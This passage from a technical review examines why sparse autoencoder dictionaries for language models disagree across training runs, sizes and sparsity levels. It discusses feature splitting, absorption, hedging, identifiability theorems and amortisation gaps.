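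For each architecture, Song and colleagues also tried several levels of sparsity and reported the result with the highest consistency. For TopK on Pythia this came from a *k* of 20, the smallest value they tried, which fits the finding that agreement falls as *k* grows. Their 0.82 therefore shows how consistent dictionaries can be when tuned for consistency, but it is weak evidence of how consistent they are when tuned for reconstruction.

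All three teams worked with Pythia 160M, so it offers the closest comparison. With 32,768 latents, the size Paulo and Belrose used, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 53% to 57% of latents, depending on the layer, reappeared in nearly every run. Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% had a counterpart in one other run. Dictionary size can't explain this gap. Paulo and Belrose's extra condition on the encoder is a plausible cause, because it can only lower the count. The teams also trained on different text, for different lengths of time and at different places in the model, and no experiment so far separates these influences.

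All of these figures probably overstate how closely independently trained sparse autoencoders would agree. Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same text in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, and Song and colleagues also kept the dataset fixed. Two laboratories that trained dictionaries for the same model independently would normally use different text and settings. Song and colleagues list changes in the training data among the sources of variation they did not test.

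## What happens to the concepts when the dictionary size or the sparsity changes?

Researchers training a dictionary choose how many latents it has and how many can be active at once. These choices affect what an individual latent stands for, as well as how many concepts the dictionary contains. If latents were the model's own concepts, the choices should affect only the number of concepts. The experiments in this section all use sparse autoencoders, so the case for applying their results to transcoders is again based on argument rather than measurement.

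### Splitting and combining

The best-known effect of size is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrower latents in place of one latent from a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as text. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give a simpler example from Gemma Scope, where one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". They don't consider splitting much of a problem, because the pieces are easy to recognise and together cover the original concept. Splitting also fits Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a small dictionary is a coarse summary of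 a larger one.

But larger dictionaries also contain latents that combine several concepts, and these fit the conjecture less well. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, all at right angles, and a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, reconstructs all nine coloured shapes perfectly with two active latents per object (an L0 of 2). A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, also reconstructs them perfectly, but with only one active latent per object (an L0 of 1).

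An L1 penalty also favours the nine combinations. The six-latent dictionary represents a blue square with an activation of 1 on "blue" and 1 on "square", for a total of 2. The nine-latent dictionary uses a single "blue square" direction, scaled to length 1, which needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. TopK with *k* = 1 favours the combinations too, because the six-latent dictionary can reconstruct only the colour or the shape, which leaves half of the squared length unexplained, while the nine-latent dictionary reconstructs both exactly.

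The nine-latent dictionary is a worse description of the network, though. It has no latent for blue, and someone reading its list of latents would think the network had learned nine separate things when it had learned six. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary would need 20 latents to represent them separately and 100 to represent every combination, so only a large dictionary has room for the combinations.

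At intermediate sizes the outcome can be arbitrary. With eight latents, a dictionary could have "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle", plus green, blue and the three shapes. It could just as well combine green with each shape, or square with each color. There are six such dictionaries, and they all have the same loss if all nine objects are equally common.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

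Leask and colleagues asked whether larger dictionaries only rework what smaller ones contain or also add something new. They used a method they call SAE stitching to move latents between their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, which range from 768 to 98,304 latents. Because a reconstruction is a sum over latents, they could add a latent from another dictionary as one more term, keeping its encoder weights and decoder direction.

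"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" classifies each latent in a larger dictionary by its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in a smaller one. A latent is novel if this similarity is below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. The threshold was based on what happened when latents were inserted into the smaller dictionary one at a time. Latents with no close match there usually lowered the reconstruction error because they added information the dictionary lacked. Those with a close match usually raised the error because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. Transferring a reconstruction latent therefore meant removing the similar latents from the smaller dictionary at the same time.

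When a dictionary with 1,536 latents was compared with one with 768, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (43%) were novel. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%, which is about half of the gap in error between the two. One of these novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error is 3.29 when this latent is active and 2.70 otherwise. The larger dictionary's error rises by about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller dictionary loses information about the phrase rather than just spreading it over other latents.

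Differences between training runs could account for only some of these novel latents. When two dictionaries of the same size were compared, 94% of latents had a counterpart in the other dictionary above the similarity threshold.

The similarity threshold alone would be weaker evidence, because a latent that only combines existing latents can fall below it and count as novel. A latent made of two equal parts at right angles has a similarity of 0.71 with each part, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. With three such parts the similarity is 0.58, so the latent counts as novel even if the smaller dictionary already contains all three. The fall in reconstruction error makes the case convincing, because adding a latent that only combined existing ones would duplicate information and raise the error.

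Swapping in reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0, making the code sparser, but had a mixed effect on reconstruction error. Some of these latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. Leask and colleagues could move gradually from the 768-latent dictionary to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest. They got similar results with two Gemma Scope dictionaries, using the lower threshold of 0.4.

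The novel latents are good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The largest dictionary is probably incomplete too, because the last doubling, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, still lowered the error from 1.21 to 1.14. Testing it the same way would require training an even larger one.

### Taking latents apart

To look for combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, with about 4 active for each direction. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

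The Einstein latent decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

One test of whether the decompositions make sense more generally used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Given descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent, the model had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong answers described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

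The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the latents of a large dictionary are approximately sums of latents from a small one, as the colour-and-shape example predicts.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" treats a sparse, readable decomposition of a latent as a sign that the latent is not atomic. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's Einstein example suggests.

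Almost 45% of the variance remains unexplained, and that part may matter most. Science, fame and Germany fit Max Planck as well as Einstein, and a capital E rules out only some of the other candidates. If the unexplained part is what distinguishes Einstein, the latent contains something that none of its listed parts do. Random directions would almost certainly have left far more variance unexplained, so the latents clearly share some structure. But a model could place physicists near one another because they appear in similar texts, without representing each one as a combination of shared parts.

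The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, with its own size, sparsity and random seed. Its training objective rewards expressing decoder directions as sparse sums, so it will produce such sums whether or not the model does anything similar. A larger meta-SAE might keep "German physicist" as a single unit, or split "science" into several. The reasons to doubt that a sparse autoencoder finds atomic units in a model's activations also apply to a sparse autoencoder trained on decoder directions.

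A direction can also have parts and still work as a unit inside the model. Suppose a later layer makes the word "relativity" more likely when the whole Einstein direction is present, but does not respond to "scientist", "German" or "famous" individually. An explanation of that layer would need to treat Einstein as a unit. One could test for this by changing the parts one at a time and checking whether each affects a separate aspect of the model's behaviour. The meta-SAE experiments measure how directions relate to each other, so they provide little evidence about how later layers use them.

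I think the safer conclusion is that dictionaries of different sizes describe the activations at different levels of detail, and the training objective gives no basis for calling one level correct. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They tested how well the single best latent in each dictionary could classify text, and no dictionary size was best on all eight datasets. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one for the task.

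### A latent with exceptions

When a latent splits, narrower latents replace it, whereas in feature absorption the broad latent remains but has exceptions that are easy to miss. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma Scope latent that seems to fire on tokens beginning with S. It detects them well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but it doesn't fire on "short". A different latent, one for variants of the word "short", fires instead.

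This second latent carries the missing information about spelling. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find the activation direction that indicates a word starts with S. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other S-words, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Setting it to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the latent's "starts with S" component, zeroing it had no significant effect.

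The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let **f**₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and **f**₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The token "short" is then **f**₁ + **f**₂, and any other S-word is **f**₁ plus directions that don't matter here. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with a degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
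|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | **f**₁ − δ**f**₂ | **f**₁ |
| Latent 2 | **f**₂ | **f**₂ + δ**f**₁ |

On the token "short", latent 1 has an activation of 1 − δ and latent 2 has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2,$$

which is exact whatever the value of δ. If the broad concept occurs alone with probability *p*₁₀ and together with the narrow one with probability *p*₁₁, the expected L1 penalty from the two latents is

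$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}.$$

The expected sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ, the degree of absorption, grows. With probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, the penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption, when latent 1 no longer fires on "short". These figures assume that latent 2's decoder direction can be longer than 1, which is not possible in standard training. With the length fixed at 1, the penalty under full absorption is about 0.27, still less than 0.30.

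Absorption can occur even when an autoencoder has enough latents for every concept. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent autoencoder on artificial data with four concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one concept occurred only alongside another.

In Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. A less sparse code helps, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that adjusting size or sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem. They probably undercounted it, because their measure counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent dominates. Their tests on language models all concern first letters, so absorption may be more or less common for other kinds of concept.

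### Too few latents

A dictionary that is too small has a different problem, called feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when two concepts are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent also picks up some of the other concept. The reconstruction error causes this, not the sparsity penalty.

In one of their examples, a first concept occurs alone in 30% of inputs, and a second occurs only together with the first, in another 10%. The autoencoder has one latent. If the latent's direction matches the first concept exactly, it reconstructs the 30% perfectly but misses the second concept in the 10%, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the direction about 17 degrees toward the second concept adds a small error on the 30% but greatly reduces the error on the 10%, so the average drops to about 0.07. Training will therefore settle on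 the tilted direction, which matches neither concept. When two concepts tend to avoid each other, the latent's direction instead includes a negative component of the second.

More latents do help with hedging. When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder two latents for two correlated concepts, it recovered both exactly. But in a strict hierarchy, where one concept never occurs without the other, an extra latent replaces hedging with absorption. A stronger sparsity penalty helps only if the correlation is positive and fairly weak. The latent that mixes in part of the second concept then also fires when that concept occurs alone, and the penalty discourages the extra firing. In a hierarchy, the second concept never occurs alone, and when the correlation is negative, the latent's negative component doesn't make it fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage hedging in either case.

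To look for hedging in language models, researchers added 64 latents to an existing dictionary and continued training. They also trained the original further without the new latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a concept that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was severe in dictionaries with up to about 4,096 latents and much weaker in larger ones, but the measure was still above zero at 65,536. The steep decline is more convincing than the nonzero result at 65,536, because random directions may be too lenient a baseline. New latents tend to point where the activations vary most, and old latents probably drift in those directions anyway.

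They also followed one new latent, in a dictionary of 8,192 latents, that came to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new direction was a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. So enlarging a dictionary changes the entries it already has, and the "rel" latent in the larger dictionary is slightly different from the one in the smaller dictionary.

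### The wrong number of active latents

Latents can mix concepts even when the dictionary is the right size. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents on artificial data made from 50 correlated concepts, 11 of them active on average. With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder recovered all 50 concepts. With L0 at 18, it learned many of them correctly but mixed others. With L0 at 5, every latent was a mixture.

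At the same L0 of 5, a dictionary of the 50 true directions had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained dictionary of mixtures had an error of 2.73. Training to reduce reconstruction error therefore favors mixtures over the true concepts when L0 is too low.

A proof in the same paper shows that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when some inputs contain more concepts than the number of latents allowed to fire. Tilting one latent by a small amount ε toward a concept that sometimes gets left out reduces the error in proportion to ε on inputs where the latent fires and that concept is left out. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to ε², which is much smaller, so a slight tilt lowers the overall error.

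However, the proof doesn't fully match the experiments. It assumes an autoencoder without bias terms and predicts positive mixing whenever one concept is left out while another fires, whether or not the two are correlated. In a smaller experiment with five concepts, the trained latents did not mix when the concepts were uncorrelated and mixed negatively when they were anti-correlated. A likely reason is that bias terms in the trained autoencoders account for the average presence of a concept, so mixing can exploit only the correlations between concepts.

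In the artificial data, the right L0 fixes the problem if the dictionary is large enough. With only 25 latents for the same 50 concepts, the best L0 was about 7.6, and even at that L0 the latents showed hedging. It also matters whether L0 rises or falls during training. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct concepts, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully learned them.

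The right L0 for a language model isn't known, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share mixed-in concepts point in more similar directions, which raises this average. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near the point where the average starts to rise as L0 decreases. Most public sparse autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so if the estimate is right, most of them mix concepts.

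I would treat the figure of 200 with some caution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some of the curves rule out very low values but are too flat to show which value is best. They also suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single L0 is right for the whole dictionary. In the work on absorption, Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the same model. They warn against treating this range as optimal because the result varied by letter, but the finding suggests that the best L0 depends on the concept.

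A higher L0 may also make dictionaries less reproducible, since agreement between random seeds fell as *k* grew. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right about low L0, some of the dictionaries that match most closely across runs may share the same mixtures.

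## Why can different dictionaries and codes fit the same activations?

Take three directions of length 1 in the plane: **a** = (1, 0), **b** = (0, 1) and **c** = (1, 1)/√2, which points halfway between the other two. The point (2, 1) has two exact descriptions:

$$(2,1) = 2\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{a} + \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c}.$$

Both codes use two latents with positive activations and leave no reconstruction error. A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 2 has the same loss for both, because its loss contains only the reconstruction error. An L1 penalty favors the second code, because its activations add up to about 2.41, compared with 3 for the first.

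The example illustrates only that codes can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed. It doesn't prove that this ambiguity is why ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries in some of the comparisons between seeds. Real training learns the dictionary too, and two runs with an L1 penalty could learn different dictionaries that each have a single best code for every input.

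### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose one vector has two different codes, **z** and **z′**, each with at most *k* active latents. Their difference has at most 2*k* nonzero entries, and the decoder matrix *D* maps it to zero. So if every set of 2*k* decoder directions is linearly independent, no vector can have two such codes. Song and colleagues start their theory from this result, known as the spark condition. With *k* = 2, the condition requires four independent directions, but a plane has only two. The activations of Pythia 160M have 768 dimensions, more than enough for the 80 independent directions that *k* = 40 requires.

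Exact uniqueness isn't much use when reconstructions contain errors, because two very different codes can produce almost the same vector if the directions are only barely independent. The classical conditions therefore require the directions to be independent by some margin.

One of them is low coherence, which means that no two directions are too similar. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions:

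$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j|, \qquad \text{and codes are unique if } k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

In the example μ is about 0.71, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single active latent.

Realistic dictionaries can't meet this condition. With *k* = 40, μ would have to be below 0.013, but any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with a similarity of at least 0.032. Trained dictionaries exceed the limit by much more. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier work that found many pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, which puts μ close to 1.

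The restricted isometry property is less strict about individual pairs. It requires that a sparse code and its reconstruction have roughly the same length:

$$\left|\frac{\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{z}\|^2} - 1\right| \le \delta.$$

If this holds with some δ below 1 for every code with up to 2*k* active latents, then two codes that each reconstruct the same input to within an error ε differ by at most 2ε/√(1−δ). The opening example violates this condition because the difference between its two codes, (1, 1, −√2), has length 2 but its reconstruction has length 0.

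Random directions satisfy the property with high probability if there are enough dimensions, but the directions in a learned dictionary aren't random. Checking whether they satisfy it is infeasible because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents out of 4,096.

### A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability without reference to any true concepts. Imagine two autoencoders trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, with encoders **f** and **f′** and dictionaries *D* and *D′*. They are nearly identifiable if a single reordering of the latents, Π, which may also flip signs, gives

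$$\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) - \Pi\,\mathbf{f}'(\mathbf{x})\| \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \|D - D'\Pi^{T}\| \le \epsilon_D$$

for almost every input **x**. Everything depends on how small the two tolerances are, because any two runs satisfy the definition if the tolerances are large enough. If two runs fail, at most one of them can have found the true concepts.

The definition treats the dictionary and the codes separately because the dictionary can be stable even when the codes are not. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing an example. For *k* = 2, the dictionary contains the two axes of a plane and two tilted directions in the same plane. Either pair can express every point in the plane, so for any encoder that uses the axes, another that uses the tilted pair makes exactly the same reconstruction error. For larger *k*, both encoders also use the same *k* − 2 additional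 axes and differ only in the last two directions.

This impossibility theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it establishes only that one such dictionary exists, and that dictionary's directions all lie in a *k*-dimensional space. For Pythia with *k* = 40, all 4,096 directions would have to lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions, and such a dictionary couldn't reconstruct the activations well. The switch can also require negative activations, which ReLU and TopK rule out. So the theorem shows that stable dictionaries don't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show how often codes are unstable in practice.

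For that, Nelson and colleagues measured code agreement directly. They matched the latents of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm and compared which latents were active on each input. If *A* is the set of active latents in one run and *B* the matched set in the other, the agreement is their intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Code overlap is 1 if two runs activate the same latents and 0 if they have none in common. The baseline was a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents and *k* = 40, trained on 512 million activations from layer 12 of Pythia 160M. Across seeds, the average dictionary similarity was 0.813, but the code overlap was 0.398.

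These two numbers are on different scales, so the gap between them looks larger than it is. With 40 active latents in each run, an overlap of 0.398 means the runs share about 23 of the 40. Random codes would share fewer than one. A latent with no real counterpart will count as a mismatch almost every time it fires, so differences between the dictionaries must cause some of the disagreement between the codes.

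Still, dictionary similarity is a poor guide to code agreement. On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the same kind of autoencoder had a similar dictionary score (0.836) but a much higher code overlap (0.519). Checking whether two runs give the same explanation of a particular sentence requires measuring code overlap.

### What would make the dictionary and the codes agree

Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result using a weaker version of restricted isometry, which they call approximate. For each pair of inputs, the isometry must hold for all codes that use only latents active on at least one of the two. It need not hold for every possible combination of latents.

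The proof treats each set of active latents as a flat patch covering the inputs that activate that set. If both autoencoders reconstruct well, and enough varied inputs share one patch in the first autoencoder and one in the second, those two patches must nearly coincide. Two patches in the first autoencoder that have exactly one latent in common cross along that latent's direction. The corresponding patches in the second must cross along nearly the same direction, so that direction must belong to one of the second autoencoder's latents. Repeating this for every latent matches the dictionaries, so the codes match too.

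The result is a bound on how far matched directions can be apart:

$$\|\mathbf{d}_i \mp \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\| \le 2\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

Here ε is the largest reconstruction error and ζ measures how varied the codes on each patch are. A similar bound holds for the codes, and both shrink to zero as ε does. The theorem has six assumptions, which apply to both runs:

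| Assumption | Does the Pythia baseline meet it? |
|---|---|
| A1. Approximate restricted isometry holds with δ below 1 | Unknown |
| A2. For every latent, some two inputs have that latent and no other in common. Any two latents also occur on some pair of inputs that share no latents | Fails for dead latents and for latents that never fire without a particular other one |
| A3. The error on every input is at most ζ(1−δ)α / (8√*k*(α+2)) | No |
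| A4. For each set of active latents, the activations spread over a region with positive volume in all *k* dimensions | At best approximately |
| A5. The inputs have bounded length | Yes, because training rescales them to length 1 |
| A6. Given the active latents, the activations minimise the reconstruction error | Probably not, but the proof turned out not to need it |

The reconstruction error most clearly fails the theorem's requirements. For inputs of length 1, ζ can't be much more than 1 and δ is at best 0, so with *k* = 40 the theorem allows an error of at most about 0.007. The Pythia baseline has a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of about 0.41, roughly 60 times that limit. With that error and the same favorable values of ζ and δ, the theorem bounds the distance between matched directions by about 31, which rules nothing out because two directions of length 1 are never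 more than 2 apart. The proof only guarantees a value of ζ below 10⁻³⁰ at this *k*, so the actual requirement is even stricter.

It is hard to judge whether A1 holds. Nelson and colleagues measured the average overlap among latents in a set by summing each latent's squared cosine similarities with the others. The baseline scored 0.183 on Pythia, and 80 random directions would score about 0.10, so the latents in a typical set overlap fairly little. However, A1 concerns the worst set. If two of the 80 latents were identical, the score would rise by only 0.025, but A1 would fail completely.

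A2 excludes strict hierarchies among latents. If a latent for "short" never fired without one for "starts with S", any two inputs that activate the first latent would also share the second. Feature absorption can remove this hierarchy because the "starts with S" latent then stops firing on "short". So a dictionary can satisfy A2 because of a defect in its latents, which shows that the theorem is about agreement rather than finding the right concepts.

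After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and found that their original version of A4 was too weak. The replacement in the table repairs the argument, though the Lean proof doesn't cover the step that derives the necessary variety from A4. No language model strictly meets A4, because a finite vocabulary and a finite context allow only finitely many activation vectors, which have no volume. A dense enough set of points might be enough in practice. Nelson and colleagues regard serious violations as pathological, because the data would need to have fewer than *k* dimensions wherever *k* latents are active. Such violations may be less unusual than this suggests if groups of latents share a low-dimensional subspace.

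Their abstract concludes that dictionaries learned in practice satisfy the approximate condition and that this makes the codes nearly identifiable. The averages they report don't establish the condition, and the reconstruction errors are too large for the theorem to apply. But runs can still agree when the assumptions fail. On artificial data, runs of one of their modified autoencoders agreed almost perfectly, even though its typical error of about 0.03 was also above the theorem's limit.

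So theory alone doesn't explain the disagreement on real activations. There are four plausible causes, and they call for different remedies.

### Several equally good optima

If several dictionaries have the same lowest loss, the random seed determines which one is learned, even with perfect training. For example, the six versions of the eight-latent dictionary for coloured shapes all have the same loss.

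Absorption gives a continuous range of dictionaries and codes that fit the same activations. In the earlier example of "short" and "starts with S", the reconstruction was exact for every degree of absorption δ, and only the L1 penalty changed, falling as δ increased. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, so if it can use two latents on "short", its loss is zero for every δ. Yet the "short" directions at the smallest and largest δ have a cosine similarity of only about 0.71.

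*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats sparse autoencoders and transcoders as one problem, in which an encoder reads one vector and a decoder predicts another. It shows that if there are more latents than true concepts, the conditions for zero loss do not uniquely determine the weights, and that some solutions have practically no loss without recovering a single true concept. In an example with four concepts, the learned encoder directions are rotated away from the true ones, and the decoder directions are rotated to compensate.

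The argument also covers transcoders, but it relies on a simplified loss that counts only inputs with a single concept present. This is accurate when concepts are extremely rare. If inputs contain one concept on average, the bound on the error from this simplification is already as large as the largest possible loss, which makes it uninformative. Language-model activations presumably contain dozens of concepts at once.

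More realistic data may also rule out many of the bad solutions. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 10 present at a time. A TopK autoencoder with 16,000 latents recovered 85% of the concepts with a similarity above 0.95, even though it had far more latents than it needed. Equally good alternatives certainly exist in simple cases, but it is an open question how much of the disagreement on language models they explain.

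### Local optima

Training can also stop at a dictionary that small adjustments don't improve, even though a better one exists. This is possible because the loss is non-convex. If it were convex, averaging the weights of two optimal dictionaries would give another optimal dictionary. But averaging two dictionaries that contain the same latents in a different order usually gives a poor one.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their runs to non-convexity. They say it creates many local optima, and they find it surprising how little these overlap. But they did not test this explanation, and non-convexity alone doesn't imply that runs will learn different latents, since a loss could be non-convex only because the order of the latents is arbitrary.

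Tang and colleagues give an example of training getting stuck. Two concepts lie along the axes of a plane, and there are two latents. The first latent fires on both concepts and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second never fires. The total squared error is 1, and small changes to the encoder or decoder don't reduce it. One latent can only produce points along one line, so the error can't fall below 1 until the second latent starts firing, but a dead latent receives no training signal that would make it fire.

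They prove that, under their simplified loss, nearly every way of grouping several concepts into one latent has such a point. These points are only "partial" minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not lower the loss. Changing both together sometimes does, so training need not get stuck at every such point.

Tang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with and without a procedure that restarts dead latents in directions the dictionary reconstructs poorly. Restarting led to a lower final loss, so the ordinary run had not reached the best possible solution. This is only indirect evidence here, because they didn't test whether restarting also made independent runs more similar.

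Training to a lower loss doesn't necessarily make runs agree more. Nelson and colleagues tested a variant with a more powerful encoder that reconstructed Pythia's activations better than the TopK baseline (a squared error of 0.148 against 0.166), but its runs agreed slightly less. They suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. The result is consistent with that, but also with a more flexible encoder having more equally good solutions.

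### An encoder that misses the best code

A standard encoder is fast because it makes a single pass over the input, but even with only the three directions in the plane, it cannot find the best code for every input. The best code here is the exact code with the smallest L1 penalty, which uses **a** and **c** for (2, 1) and **b** and **c** for (1, 2). In general, the best activation for **c** is √2 times the smaller of the two coordinates. But whenever a latent is on, the encoder computes its activation as the same weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, and no single weighted sum gives the smaller coordinate on both sides of the diagonal.

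The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder always has a gap when there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more can be active together, even if the dictionary satisfies restricted isometry. This worst-case result requires the encoder to handle every possible sparse code, so an encoder could still do well on the inputs that actually occur.

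The gap is large in experiments with artificial data. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated vectors with 768 dimensions from known dictionaries, with about 60 concepts present at a time. After training autoencoders with the correct number of latents, they froze the dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a search for the best code for each input. Dictionary recovery in the table is the average cosine similarity to the true directions, and code recovery is the correlation between the learned and true activations:

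| Architecture | Latents | Dictionary recovery | Code recovery with encoder | Code recovery with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

When the dictionary is nearly correct, the encoder is the main problem, and replacing it with a per-input search for the code fixes most of the error, but a better search can't help if the dictionary is wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Autoencoders recovered codes less well than a per-input search, even where theory guarantees that exact recovery is possible. Replacing their encoders with the search after training did not close the gap, but a method that used the search while learning its own dictionary did much better.

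On real activations, searching more carefully for codes after training seems to reduce the overlap between runs. Nelson and colleagues applied orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a code by repeatedly adding the latent that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, to their frozen TopK dictionaries. The overlap fell from 0.398 to 0.350 on Pythia and from 0.519 to 0.320 on DINOv2. If the encoder's mistakes on a good dictionary were the main cause of the disagreement, the overlap should have risen. Matching pursuit is also approximate, however, so an exact search might behave differently.

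The encoder could still matter during training. Each dictionary update depends on the current codes, so poor codes can steer the dictionary towards poor directions, which may differ between runs. Choi and colleagues propose this explanation, and their runs agreed more when a per-input search was used throughout training. They also changed other parts of the procedure, so the improvement can't be attributed to the search alone.

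### Too few examples of rare concepts

A latent that fires twice per million tokens has about 1,000 examples in a training run of 500 million tokens. That isn't many for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions when dozens of other latents are active on the same tokens.

Scarce examples lead two runs to disagree because they make the loss nearly flat. A mistake about a concept that occurs twice per million tokens adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to correct the direction that the random seed started with. Scarcity alone would not make the runs differ, since in most of the experiments both runs saw the same text in the same order and so had the same few examples. If those examples determined a single best direction and training found it, the runs would agree on it, even if it was wrong.

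The theorem that Song and colleagues rely on gives an idea of how much data a guarantee can require. It uses a specially chosen set of

$$n = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse codes for a dictionary of *m* latents. For their artificial data, with 16 latents and *k* = 3, this comes to 940,800. They trained on 50,000 data points and still recovered the true directions almost perfectly, so the number is far more than training needs. For 16,384 latents and *k* = 20, it is around 10¹³³, which no dataset will ever reach.

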